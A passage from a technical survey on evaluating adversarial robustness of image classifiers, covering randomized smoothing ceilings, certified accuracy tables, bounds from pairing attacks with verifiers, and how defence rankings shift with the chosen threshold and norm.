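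They set the failure probability α to 0.001, so each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large. In a test set of 10,000 images, we should expect no more than ten false guarantees. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a method without random sampling, argues that even this rate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies of each image. But when the classifier gives every copy the same label, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius, though no number of copies brings α to zero.

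Certifying one ImageNet image by sampling took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on their hardware, so they certified 500 images. At that speed, 50,000 images would take about 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (2026) tries to avoid this computation time by training a second network to predict the vote shares directly.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even if all n copies get the same label, the confidence bound stays below 1. It equals α^(1/n), so no certified radius can exceed σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, the ceilings are:

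| Noisy copies per input | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83σ | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

More sampling raises the ceiling on the certified radius very slowly, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of each input. Every curve of certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at a radius fixed by σ, n and α, however robust the classifier is. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows this with a linear classifier. At σ = 1, the certified radius stops growing once an input is a distance of about 4 from the decision boundary, even if the input moves farther away.

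Some published radii equal this ceiling. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 200 copies per input. On one data set, its median certified radius is 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1.0. These values match the first row of the table, and the median quadruples because σ does. The median shows that all 200 copies agreed for at least half of the inputs, but it does not measure how far away the nearest errors are.

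### More noise or more agreement

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p. An image with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58. If p falls to 0.90 when σ doubles to 0.5, the radius still grows to 0.64, even though the base classifier misclassifies ten times as many noisy copies. If p falls to 0.85, the radius shrinks to 0.52. *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* (2023) describes this pattern for a single image: as σ increases from zero, the radius typically rises while p stays close to 1, then falls as more copies land in other classes.

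According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with p of at least Φ(ε/σ). At ε = 0.5, the base classifier must be right on at least 97.7% of the noisy copies if σ is 0.25, 84.1% if σ is 0.5, and 69.1% if σ is 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues reported these certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 in 2019, with a separately trained network for each σ:

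| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The certified accuracy curves for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 cross just below a radius of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 threshold for this data set. The curves for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 cross at about 1.0. The network with σ = 0.12 has 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 and 0% at 0.5, because the largest radius it can certify is 0.46.

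The paper's summary of the ImageNet results mistakenly lists 19% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 for σ = 0.5. That radius is above the model's ceiling of 1.91. In the full results, certified accuracy at this radius is zero for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0. The summary therefore also lists the wrong clean accuracy beside the 19%, giving 57% instead of the σ = 1.0 model's 44%.

### Newer curves, and the best σ at each radius

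Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested a newer kind of base classifier on CIFAR-10. A diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, first cleans each noisy copy, and a pretrained classifier then labels it. With 10,000 copies per image, the certified accuracies were:

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
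| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 19.5% | 11.2% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Best σ at each radius | 86.6% | 57.0% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 19.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| σ chosen for each image | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 19.9% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 has risen from 42% in 2019 to 57%. There has been no such progress at σ = 1.0, partly because of the smaller number of copies.

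The curves for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 cross between 0.5 and 0.75, below both ceilings, so the two models really do change order. The σ = 0.5 model still leads the σ = 1.0 model at 1.5, but then drops to zero because 10,000 copies are too few to certify anything beyond 1.60. With 100,000 copies, its curve would continue to 1.91 and might cross the σ = 1.0 curve later.

Many papers report only the accuracy for the best σ at each radius, as in the fourth row. Sun and colleagues recommend this in their paper on the average certified radius because it shows what a training method can achieve when the developer knows the relevant threshold in advance. But no single model has all the accuracies in that row. A developer who wants the 7.3% accuracy at radius 1.75 must use σ = 1.0 and accept a clean accuracy of 48.0% instead of 86.6%. The operator also can't choose a model to suit each attack, because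 the attack's size is unknown when the image arrives.

Choosing σ separately for each image would give one deployable model, but an attacker might then alter the image so that the system picks a different σ. Dual smoothing, the method in the 2025 paper, addresses this by choosing σ with a second smoothed network and certifying that the choice stays the same within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of that radius and the classifier's own. Certification takes about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

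Plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 does better than dual smoothing (last row) at every radius in the table up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 does better from 1.25 onwards, although *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes its method as strong at both small and large radii. Fine-tuning the classifier raises dual smoothing's certified accuracy to 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 8.8% at radius 1.75, but the σ = 0.5 model reaches 49.5% at radius 0.5 without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 also beats the fine-tuned version at each reported radius up to 1.5. Dual smoothing's advantage over σ = 0.5 is some certified accuracy at radii larger than σ = 0.5 can certify.

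### The case against the average certified radius

Besides showing that a classifier with only one answer can have a high average certified radius, Sun and colleagues made a broader objection that applies to ordinary trained models. The rate at which the radius grows with p is

dR/dp = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

where φ is the height of the bell curve. This rate is 2.5σ at p = 0.5, about 38σ at 0.99 and about 300σ at 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with p below one half adds nothing, so a training method can improve its score by giving up on hard images and perfecting easy ones.

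Sun and colleagues found signs of this in published methods when they measured how strongly each image influences the network's weights on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. In plain training on noisy images, hard images had about twice as much influence as easy ones. In CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest average radius, easy images had more than four times as much influence as hard ones.

They then built a method that favours easy images on purpose. Partway through training it discards the images with low p. It shows the network images with large radii more often, and for easy images it searches for noise of the same length that causes an error. The results at σ = 0.5 were:

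| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The new method had the highest average radius at all three values of σ tested on CIFAR-10, though its lead over CAT-RS was tiny at 0.25 and 0.5. At σ = 0.5, its average radius was 35% higher than plain training's, but its clean accuracy was 9.4 points lower. Average radius is also biased towards large σ. As σ increased from 0.25 to 1.0, the method's average radius rose from 0.564 to 0.844, while its clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 42.0%.

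Ignoring hard images is sometimes worthwhile, however. At σ = 0.25, discarding them without the other two changes lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised certified accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points at the other radii. Most of the loss at this σ came from the search for harmful noise. Sun and colleagues also accept that the field has made real progress at large radii, but they object to how papers claim it. Of the 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed, seven claimed the best results based on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

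When papers use different numbers of copies or failure probabilities, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the whole distribution of p, measured with about 100,000 copies per image. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for a test with fewer copies without running the model again. At σ = 1.0, a test with 100 copies and a failure probability of 0.01 requires p ≥ 0.81 to certify a radius of 0.5. In the distribution for their own model, 31.6% of images meet this requirement, compared with 36.5% certified in the full test.

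One model counts as better than another only if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images above p, so many pairs of models can't be ranked. This comparison works only at a fixed σ, because the same p gives twice the radius when σ doubles. To compare models with different σ, a reader still has to convert p into radii and choose which thresholds matter.

Not all later papers have followed the advice. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still lists the average certified radius, though alongside certified accuracy at each radius. On MNIST at σ = 0.25, the best average it lists is 0.933, so close to the usual ceiling of 0.95 that further improvement would barely raise the average. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a mean certified radius for a model that estimates people's ages. The mean radius grows with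 σ, but so does the error in the estimated ages.

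## Attacks and proofs run on the same model

If a tester runs a verifier and an attack on the same model and the same image, the certified radius gives a lower bound on r(x), and the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds gives an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is the remaining uncertainty about r(x).

### How a search over ε narrows the bracket

Suppose an image's minimal distance is 7.3/255. A verifier can prove the image safe up to 5.2/255, and an attack succeeds at every threshold from 9.1/255 upwards. The tester searches multiples of 1/255 from 0 to 16/255.

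At 8/255, the attack fails and the verifier returns "unknown", so the result doesn't determine which half an ordinary binary search should try next. The tester has to run two searches instead. To find the largest provable threshold, the tester tries 4/255 (proved), 6/255 (unknown) and 5/255 (proved). To find the smallest threshold at which the attack succeeds, the tester tries 12/255 (success), 10/255 (success) and 9/255 (failure). The resulting bracket runs from 5/255 to 10/255.

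A finer grid, or a smaller tolerance in a search without a grid, would narrow this bracket to between 5.2/255 and 9.1/255 but no further, because the remaining width comes from the attack and the verifier. The tester can also lower the upper end without running another attack, by measuring the perturbation. If the attack at 10/255 succeeds without changing any value by more than 9.4/255, the upper end is 9.4/255.

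Running the attack longer can only lower the upper end of the bracket, and running an incomplete verifier longer can only raise the lower end. An exact verifier can move both ends, because it either proves safety or returns a real error. With unlimited time, it would shrink the bracket in this example to the grid step from 7/255 to 8/255. With a time limit, the queries closest to r(x) are the most likely to go unfinished, because they tend to take longest.

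The bracket also depends on the range of the grid. Its lower end is 0 if the verifier can't prove robustness at the smallest threshold, and it has no upper end if the attack fails at the largest. For the one-input classifier used earlier to explain verification, the bracket has no upper end when the gradient attack starts from the clean input.

### An early measurement of the gap

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examined how much of the gap a better relaxation could close. It showed that many verifiers of the time were versions of one method, which encloses each ReLU separately in a simple shape. No verifier of this type can beat the version that uses the tightest shape for every ReLU and solves the resulting linear programs exactly. Salman and colleagues ran that version on a cluster of 1,000 machines,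 in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time.

They then used binary search to find upper and lower bounds on the smallest adversarial ℓ∞ distance for ten images from each data set. On MNIST, the distances found by PGD were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. The best relaxation improved only slightly on the much faster method of Wong and Kolter, so any amount of refinement to verifiers of this type would still leave most of the gap.

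Salman and colleagues also measured error rates at fixed thresholds, adding an exact solver with a limit of one hour. The results below are for one MNIST network with ordinary training and two hidden layers of 100 units:

| | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error found by PGD | 10.1% | 20.4% | 53.4% |
| Error found by the exact solver | 10.2% | 20.4% | 53.4% |
| Verified error, exact solver | 13.5% | 48.7% | 94.0% |
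| Verified error, best relaxation | 26.4% | 65.7% | 98.0% |
| Verified error, Wong and Kolter's method | 35.1% | 75.9% | 99.4% |

With the same network and time limit, the exact solver leaves 3.3% of the images undecided at a noise threshold of 0.02 and 40.7% at 0.05. A tester who used only the smaller threshold might have concluded that attack and proof results nearly match on this network.

At any threshold ε, the difference between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is the share of images whose bracket, the interval from certified radius to attack distance, contains ε. If every certified radius were half the attack distance, these undecided images would be the ones with attack distances between ε and 2ε. There would be few of them when ε is tiny, many when ε is close to the typical attack distance, and none when ε exceeds every attack distance. The gap can therefore grow with ε even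 when the ratio of certified radius to attack distance is the same for every image. Integrated over all thresholds, the gap equals the average bracket width.

For the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the exact solver finished on every image, so the true robust error is known. Salman and colleagues trained a separate network for each threshold:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
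|---|---|---|---|---|
| True robust error | 14.5% | 36.3% | 59.9% | 83.2% |
| Missed by PGD (points) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Added by the best relaxation (points) | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Most of the gap comes from the proof at 0.1 and from the attack at the larger thresholds. Without the exact answer, a tester would have seen gaps of 1.8 to 3.9 points but couldn't have told how much each method contributed.

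### Critical ε and its distribution

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) found lower and upper bounds on the distance for every image in a sample and studied how the distances are distributed. They define an image's critical ε as the largest threshold at which no permitted perturbation causes an error. It differs from r(x) only by the infinitesimal step from the last safe perturbation to the first harmful one.

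In practice, the value recorded for each image is the largest threshold on a grid that the verifier has proved safe, so it never exceeds the image's true critical ε. If the true critical ε is 0.0035 and the verifier proves safety at 0.003 but finds an error at 0.005, the recorded value is 0.003. The same rule applies when queries between a proof and an error run out of time or memory.

The main experiment covered 12 fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST, all with ordinary training and all used in earlier verification papers. Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and for each network kept those it classified correctly. This gave 2,301 network-image pairs. The grid had 200 ℓ∞ thresholds from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. An exact branch-and-bound verifier had one hour of processor time per query.

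Because the running time of a query is unpredictable, the search runs several at once. With two queries, it tests thresholds one third and two thirds of the way through the remaining range. If a proof at the larger threshold or an error at the smaller one arrives first, that result settles both queries, and the search cancels the one still running. On the training images, running two queries cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but raised processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. At that rate, the training images alone took roughly 170 days of processor time.

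In 2,240 of the 2,301 searches, the bracket between the last proof and the first error was as narrow as the grid allowed. The other 61 searches (2.6%) had an unfinished query inside the bracket.

### What a single threshold would have hidden

Many earlier papers tested these networks at ε = 0.012. On the training images, the network labelled "net" has a robust accuracy of 100% at that threshold, and "relu_4_1024" has 93%. At 0.04, "net" falls to 49% and "relu_4_1024" to 66%, so the order reverses. These percentages leave out images that a network misclassifies without any perturbation. If we count those as errors, the order still reverses, with "net" at about 99% and "relu_4_1024" at about 86% for ε = 0.012, and about 49% and 61% for ε = 0.04.

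The perfect score at 0.012 also doesn't show how close "net" is to failing. Its smallest recorded critical ε is 0.013, the next grid value above 0.012. Its mean critical ε is 0.042, compared with 0.073 for "relu_4_1024", whose smallest recorded value is 0.005. "Net" has no very fragile images but few robust ones, and a score at one threshold can't show both. The threshold changes the ranking of some pairs of networks but not others. "Relu_4_1024" is more robust than "nn" at every threshold, but its curve crosses that of "net_256x6" between 0.06 and 0.08.

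Two networks may also fail on different images. Bosman and colleagues compared how each pair of networks ranks the same images by distance, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For the pair "net" and "relu_4_1024", it was only 0.18 and 0.13, so an image that is hard to attack on one may be easy on the other. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distribution of distances for an MNIST classifier also usually differs significantly between digits.

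### Does the distribution have a simple shape?

For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. If this held exactly, the mean and standard deviation would be enough to describe the whole robustness curve. For the network "relu_9_200", the mean distance on training images is 0.072 and the standard deviation is 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values predicts a robust accuracy of 83% at ε = 0.04 and 18% at ε = 0.1, without a separate test at either threshold.

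The evidence for this shape is weaker at small thresholds. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical distance between the measured curve and the proposed one. With about 95 images, the standard version of the test rejects a curve only if it is wrong by around 14 percentage points somewhere, so a few fragile images hardly affect the result. The log-normal curve for "relu_9_200" puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.005, but the smallest recorded value among its 95 training images is 0.003. Unless an unfinished query explains that value, the fitted curve badly understates the risk at small thresholds.

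The same caution applies to the comparison of training and test images. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference for any network and concluded that distances measured on training images also describe new ones. But the mean distance is lower on the test images for ten of the networks, equal for two and higher for none. All 12 networks were evaluated on the same images, so these results aren't independent. They still suggest that robustness is slightly lower on new images, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

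For five of the networks, Bosman and colleagues measured 400 more training images and found no significant change in the distribution. This supports using about 100 images to estimate its overall shape.

### Wider brackets on harder networks

The narrow brackets did not carry over to larger networks or to networks with adversarial training. For most of these, Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024. They again allowed one hour per query. They added CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with thresholds in steps of 1/255 (0.0039). The table shows some of the results on test images:

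| Network and data | Training | Unfinished query inside the bracket | No query solved | Average bracket width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024, MNIST | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024, MNIST | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| convMedG, MNIST | Ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| convMedG, MNIST | PGD at 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| GTSRB_7_1024, traffic signs | Ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
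| GTSRB_7_1024, traffic signs | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| conv_big, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| conv_big, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |
| resnet_4b, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 12% | 19% | 0.004 |
| resnet_4b, CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 3% | 60% | 0.027 |

For conv_big with PGD training, the average bracket is almost 12/255 wide, which is more than the usual CIFAR-10 threshold of 8/255. The average understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the 47% of images for which no query finished. The 3% figure for resnet_4b is misleading for the same reason. Few of its brackets contain an unfinished query, but most of its images have no bracket.

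Adversarial training raised the recorded distances of most networks, but it also widened most of the brackets. For a small convolutional MNIST network, the average width was 0.012 with ordinary training and 0.037 with PGD training, but only 0.006 with DiffAI, which builds a verifier's approximation into the training loss. This exception suggests that brackets widen when training makes a network harder to attack but not easier to verify. DiffAI does both, like the certified training methods described earlier.

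Bosman and colleagues judged the CIFAR-10 results too incomplete to analyse further. The log-normal shape also did not hold for many of the other networks in this part of the study. When the brackets are wide, the recorded distribution depends partly on which queries finished in time, so its shape may differ from that of the true distances.

### Using attacks for the upper end

In these experiments, the verifier supplied both ends of the bracket, but an attack can supply the upper end with much less computation. Even the 2,000 passes per image that AttackBench allows should take only seconds on a small MNIST network, whereas the exact search needed hours of processor time. The *How to guides* for VERONA, the software that Bosman and colleagues released, list the fast gradient sign method, PGD and AutoAttack as alternatives to a verifier.

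The accuracy lost through this shortcut depends on the attack and the network. On the networks that Salman and colleagues could solve exactly, PGD missed between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points of error, so a robustness curve drawn from its results would have been slightly too high at those thresholds. On the 12 MNIST networks, nearly every upper end is one grid step above the lower end, so an attack that found the errors at the upper ends would reproduce the verified distribution almost exactly.

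On harder networks, the upper and lower ends differ. Bosman and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the distributions of proved thresholds and thresholds with known errors for all the fully connected traffic-sign networks. A tester with only attack results would see the more favourable thresholds and would not know that the proved ones were much lower.

### A quantum classifier with a gap of 0.003

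Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, reported a very narrow bracket for a different kind of model, a classifier that runs on 20 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. It encodes an input in the qubits' state, applies a sequence of trained operations and measures one output qubit. The measurement gives a probability p for one of two classes, and the predicted class changes at p = 0.5.

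One task was to distinguish the handwritten letters Q and T. The other was to recognize whether a 20-qubit quantum state had been "excited" by a rotation. The attack was a version of the fast gradient sign method that changes only the most influential inputs, because computing gradients on quantum hardware requires many runs. For the letters, it changed the 15% of pixels that accounted for about 90% of the total gradient.

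Zhang and colleagues raised the perturbation strength until p crossed 0.5. They took the infidelity between the original and perturbed states at that point as the upper end of the bracket. Infidelity measures the distance between the quantum states rather than the change in pixel values. It is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that can be told apart with certainty by a measurement.

The lower end comes from a formula:

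R = ½(√p₁ − √p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct and the competing class. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.316. Their difference is 0.632, its square is 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. No state with an infidelity below 0.2 from the original can change the prediction.

The proof relies on a limit to what any measurement can reveal. If two states have fidelity F, which is one minus the infidelity, and a measurement gives them probabilities (p₁, p₂) and (q₁, q₂), then

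√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) ≥ √F

At the point where the prediction changes, q₁ and q₂ are both 0.5. With p₁ = 0.9, the left side is 0.894, so F can be at most 0.8 and the infidelity must be at least 0.2.

Over ten samples per task, the measured infidelity exceeded this limit by an average of 2.96 × 10⁻³ for the letters and 3.25 × 10⁻³ for the quantum states. A gap of 0.003 is 1.5% of the limit for a sample with p₁ = 0.9, but about 30% for a sample with p₁ = 0.6, where the limit is only 0.01.

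### Infidelity at the output and at the input

Zhang and colleagues took the small gap as evidence that their attack is nearly optimal. Their main text defines the distance between input states, but their supplement defines both states in the formula as output-qubit states, and the experiment measured infidelity on that qubit. This changes what we can conclude about the input from the bracket.

Quantum operations can't make two states easier to tell apart, so the infidelity at the output is never larger than the infidelity at the input. If the infidelity between the original and perturbed inputs is less than 0.2, the infidelity between their outputs is too, and the prediction stays the same.

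The bracket for the output runs from 0.2 to 0.203, but only its lower end carries over to the input. If an attack changes the prediction with an output infidelity of 0.203, the infidelity between the two 20-qubit inputs might be 0.203, 0.6 or close to 1, because the circuit may discard most of the difference.

A small gap at the output also provides little information about the attack. If the output qubit is in a pure state (one without noise) and the perturbation rotates it directly towards the decision boundary, then at p₁ = 0.9 the infidelity at the boundary is exactly 0.2, whatever change to the input caused the rotation. An attack that altered far more pixels than necessary would produce the same zero gap. The real qubit is noisy, but Zhang and colleagues report that its response fits the pattern of a single-qubit rotation.

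Their measurements support the formula as a tight limit for the output qubit. To show that the attack is nearly optimal, they would need to compare the pixel changes it requires with a proved minimum, or at least with the changes stronger attacks require. In a 12-qubit simulation, changing the top 25% of pixels was about as effective as changing all of them. This supports attacking only some pixels, but it compares the method only with its own unrestricted version.

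### When a small gap is informative

A narrow bracket estimates r(x) precisely only if both ends bound the same distance, measured at the same point in the model and in the same norm. Its width should also be small compared with that distance or with the difference between the models being compared. An uncertainty of 0.003 matters little for an MNIST image with a distance of 0.07, but it could reverse the order of two images with distances of 0.004 and 0.006.

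Even wide brackets can be enough to rank models. If one model's average lower end is above another's average upper end on the same images, the first model has the larger mean distance, regardless of how the unfinished queries would have ended. This comparison requires a bracket for every image, because leaving out images for which no query finished could favour the model with more of them.

A small gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy at one ε is weaker evidence, because it means only that few brackets contain that ε. This can happen because the brackets are narrow, or because nearly all distances are well above or well below ε. Testing several thresholds around the typical distance would distinguish the two cases, as it did for Salman and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network.

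There is also a theoretical reason not to assume that a small gap will stay small on larger models. The survey *SoK* (2020) cites a proof that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any fixed fraction of the exact distance on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. A fast verifier that proves 90% of the distance on small networks may therefore prove far less on others. The result is about the worst case, and training can produce large networks that are easier to verify, so a tester has to measure the bracket again for each new model.

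## Published robustness figures compared at other thresholds

For most published defences, the only robustness figure is accuracy under attack at one threshold. In 2020, Risse and colleagues examined how much comparisons between defences depend on the choice of threshold. Their review included 12 papers that gave results for a single threshold, five for a few thresholds and five for a wide range. Of the last five, three studied randomized smoothing, which gives each image a radius anyway, and one gave a theoretical error bound. Only Maini, Wong and Kolter had measured a complete curve for networks without random noise.

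Risse and colleagues then attacked five published CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent. All five were small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Two of them used maximum margin regularization (MMR), which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The ℓ∞ errors on the full test set were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
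| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Of the four robust networks, the adversarially trained one ranks first at a noise threshold of 1/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it falls far behind Wong and Kolter's method, which it leads by 5 points at 1/255 and trails by 11 at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255.

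All of these errors were measured with an attack, so the true errors may be higher. A stronger attack would have to find errors on another 19% of the images for Wong and Kolter's network alone to undo the reversal at 8/255. That seems unlikely, because the same kind of attack missed less than 3 percentage points of error on the MNIST networks of this type that Salman and colleagues solved exactly.

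The test at 8/255 may still be unfair to some of the networks. Risse and colleagues report that one CIFAR-10 network, which uses MMR and adversarial training, was trained at a threshold of 2/255, a quarter of the test value. They justify the larger values by noting that papers typically test CIFAR-10 at thresholds up to 10/255.

Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking, even at customary thresholds. One network was trained with MMR and adversarial training for an ℓ2 threshold of 0.1, and another was trained with MMR for several norms. The first network was more robust than the second at an ℓ∞ threshold of 2/255, but less robust at the ℓ2 threshold it was trained for.

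### A bend at the training threshold

Risse and colleagues also found that two robustness curves changed slope at about 0.1, the ℓ∞ threshold for which the networks had been trained. One curve was for MNIST and the other for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They had trained the networks themselves or taken published ones.

Adversarial training could produce such a bend because it penalizes only errors within the training threshold. Once an image's nearest error lies slightly beyond 0.1, moving that error farther away improves the training loss very little. Many images can therefore end up with their nearest error just past the threshold.

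Suppose two networks each keep 90% accuracy at 0.1. In the first, the remaining correct predictions fail at distances spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.4, and in the second they all fail between 0.1 and 0.12. At 0.12, the first network still has 84% accuracy and the second has none. A curve of accuracy against threshold reveals this difference, which a test at 0.1 alone would miss. Risse and colleagues suggest that the bend in such a curve may be a sign of overfitting to the training threshold.

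### The same attack results summarized in two ways

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 defences with 15 attacks. They found that which of two defences was more robust could change with the threshold or the number of attack steps, and recommended plotting robustness as a curve against each.

One of their tables lists the median ℓ∞ distance beside the accuracy at 8/255, and the two measures sometimes rank networks differently. Under an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, a network that adds random noise to its own layers had a median distance of 0.018, against 0.016 for a certified network. At 8/255 (0.031), however, the certified network had the higher accuracy, 34.3% against 23.5%. The two networks' accuracy curves under this attack must therefore cross between 0.018 and 0.031.

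Under DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, the noisy network scored higher on both measures. But its accuracy was 35.9% under DeepFool and only 23.5% under the other attack, so DeepFool missed errors that the network makes. Under the most damaging attack for each network, the certified network again has the smaller median distance and the higher accuracy at 8/255.

### Thirty defences at ten thresholds

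Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with much stronger networks. They attacked 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, each on 1,000 images, in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The attacks came from a pool of seven minimum-norm methods, each with up to 1,000 queries per run. Some runs started from random points, and others aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong labels. An algorithm built the combination by starting with no attacks and repeatedly adding the queries that most improved AttackBench's score relative to the computation they required.

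This produced sets of attacks that used 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The algorithm used 17 of the defences, and the average scores on the other 13 were within 0.4 points of the averages on the first 17.

At the usual thresholds, the 12,000-query set was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 of those defences in ℓ2, ten in ℓ1 and five in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of only 0.2 points. In ℓ2, the new attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. They reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack.

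Scionis and colleagues then used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten thresholds. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking across these thresholds. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places.

### Why the rankings moved

Much of the movement in ℓ2 probably comes from mixing networks trained for different norms. Only four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences had been trained for ℓ2 alone, and one for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. The other 15 were tested in ℓ2 without having been trained for it.

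We can see the effect by ranking the networks at ℓ2 0.5 and then by their average ℓ2 distance, using the results of the 12,000-query attacks. The table identifies each network by its first author:

| Network | Trained for | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 | Place at ℓ2 0.5 | Place by average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Wang | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 8 |
| Cui | ℓ∞ | 70.1% | 6 | 9 |
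| Jiang | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 3 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 7 |

The Jiang network rises by 11 places because its accuracy falls more slowly beyond 0.5 than that of the ℓ∞ networks around it. The two rankings nearly agree in ℓ∞, the norm that 12 of the 20 networks were trained for. No network moves by more than two places there, except for three that have no accuracy left at 8/255. For networks trained for ℓ∞, a ranking at 8/255 is therefore a fairly good guide to the ranking by average distance.

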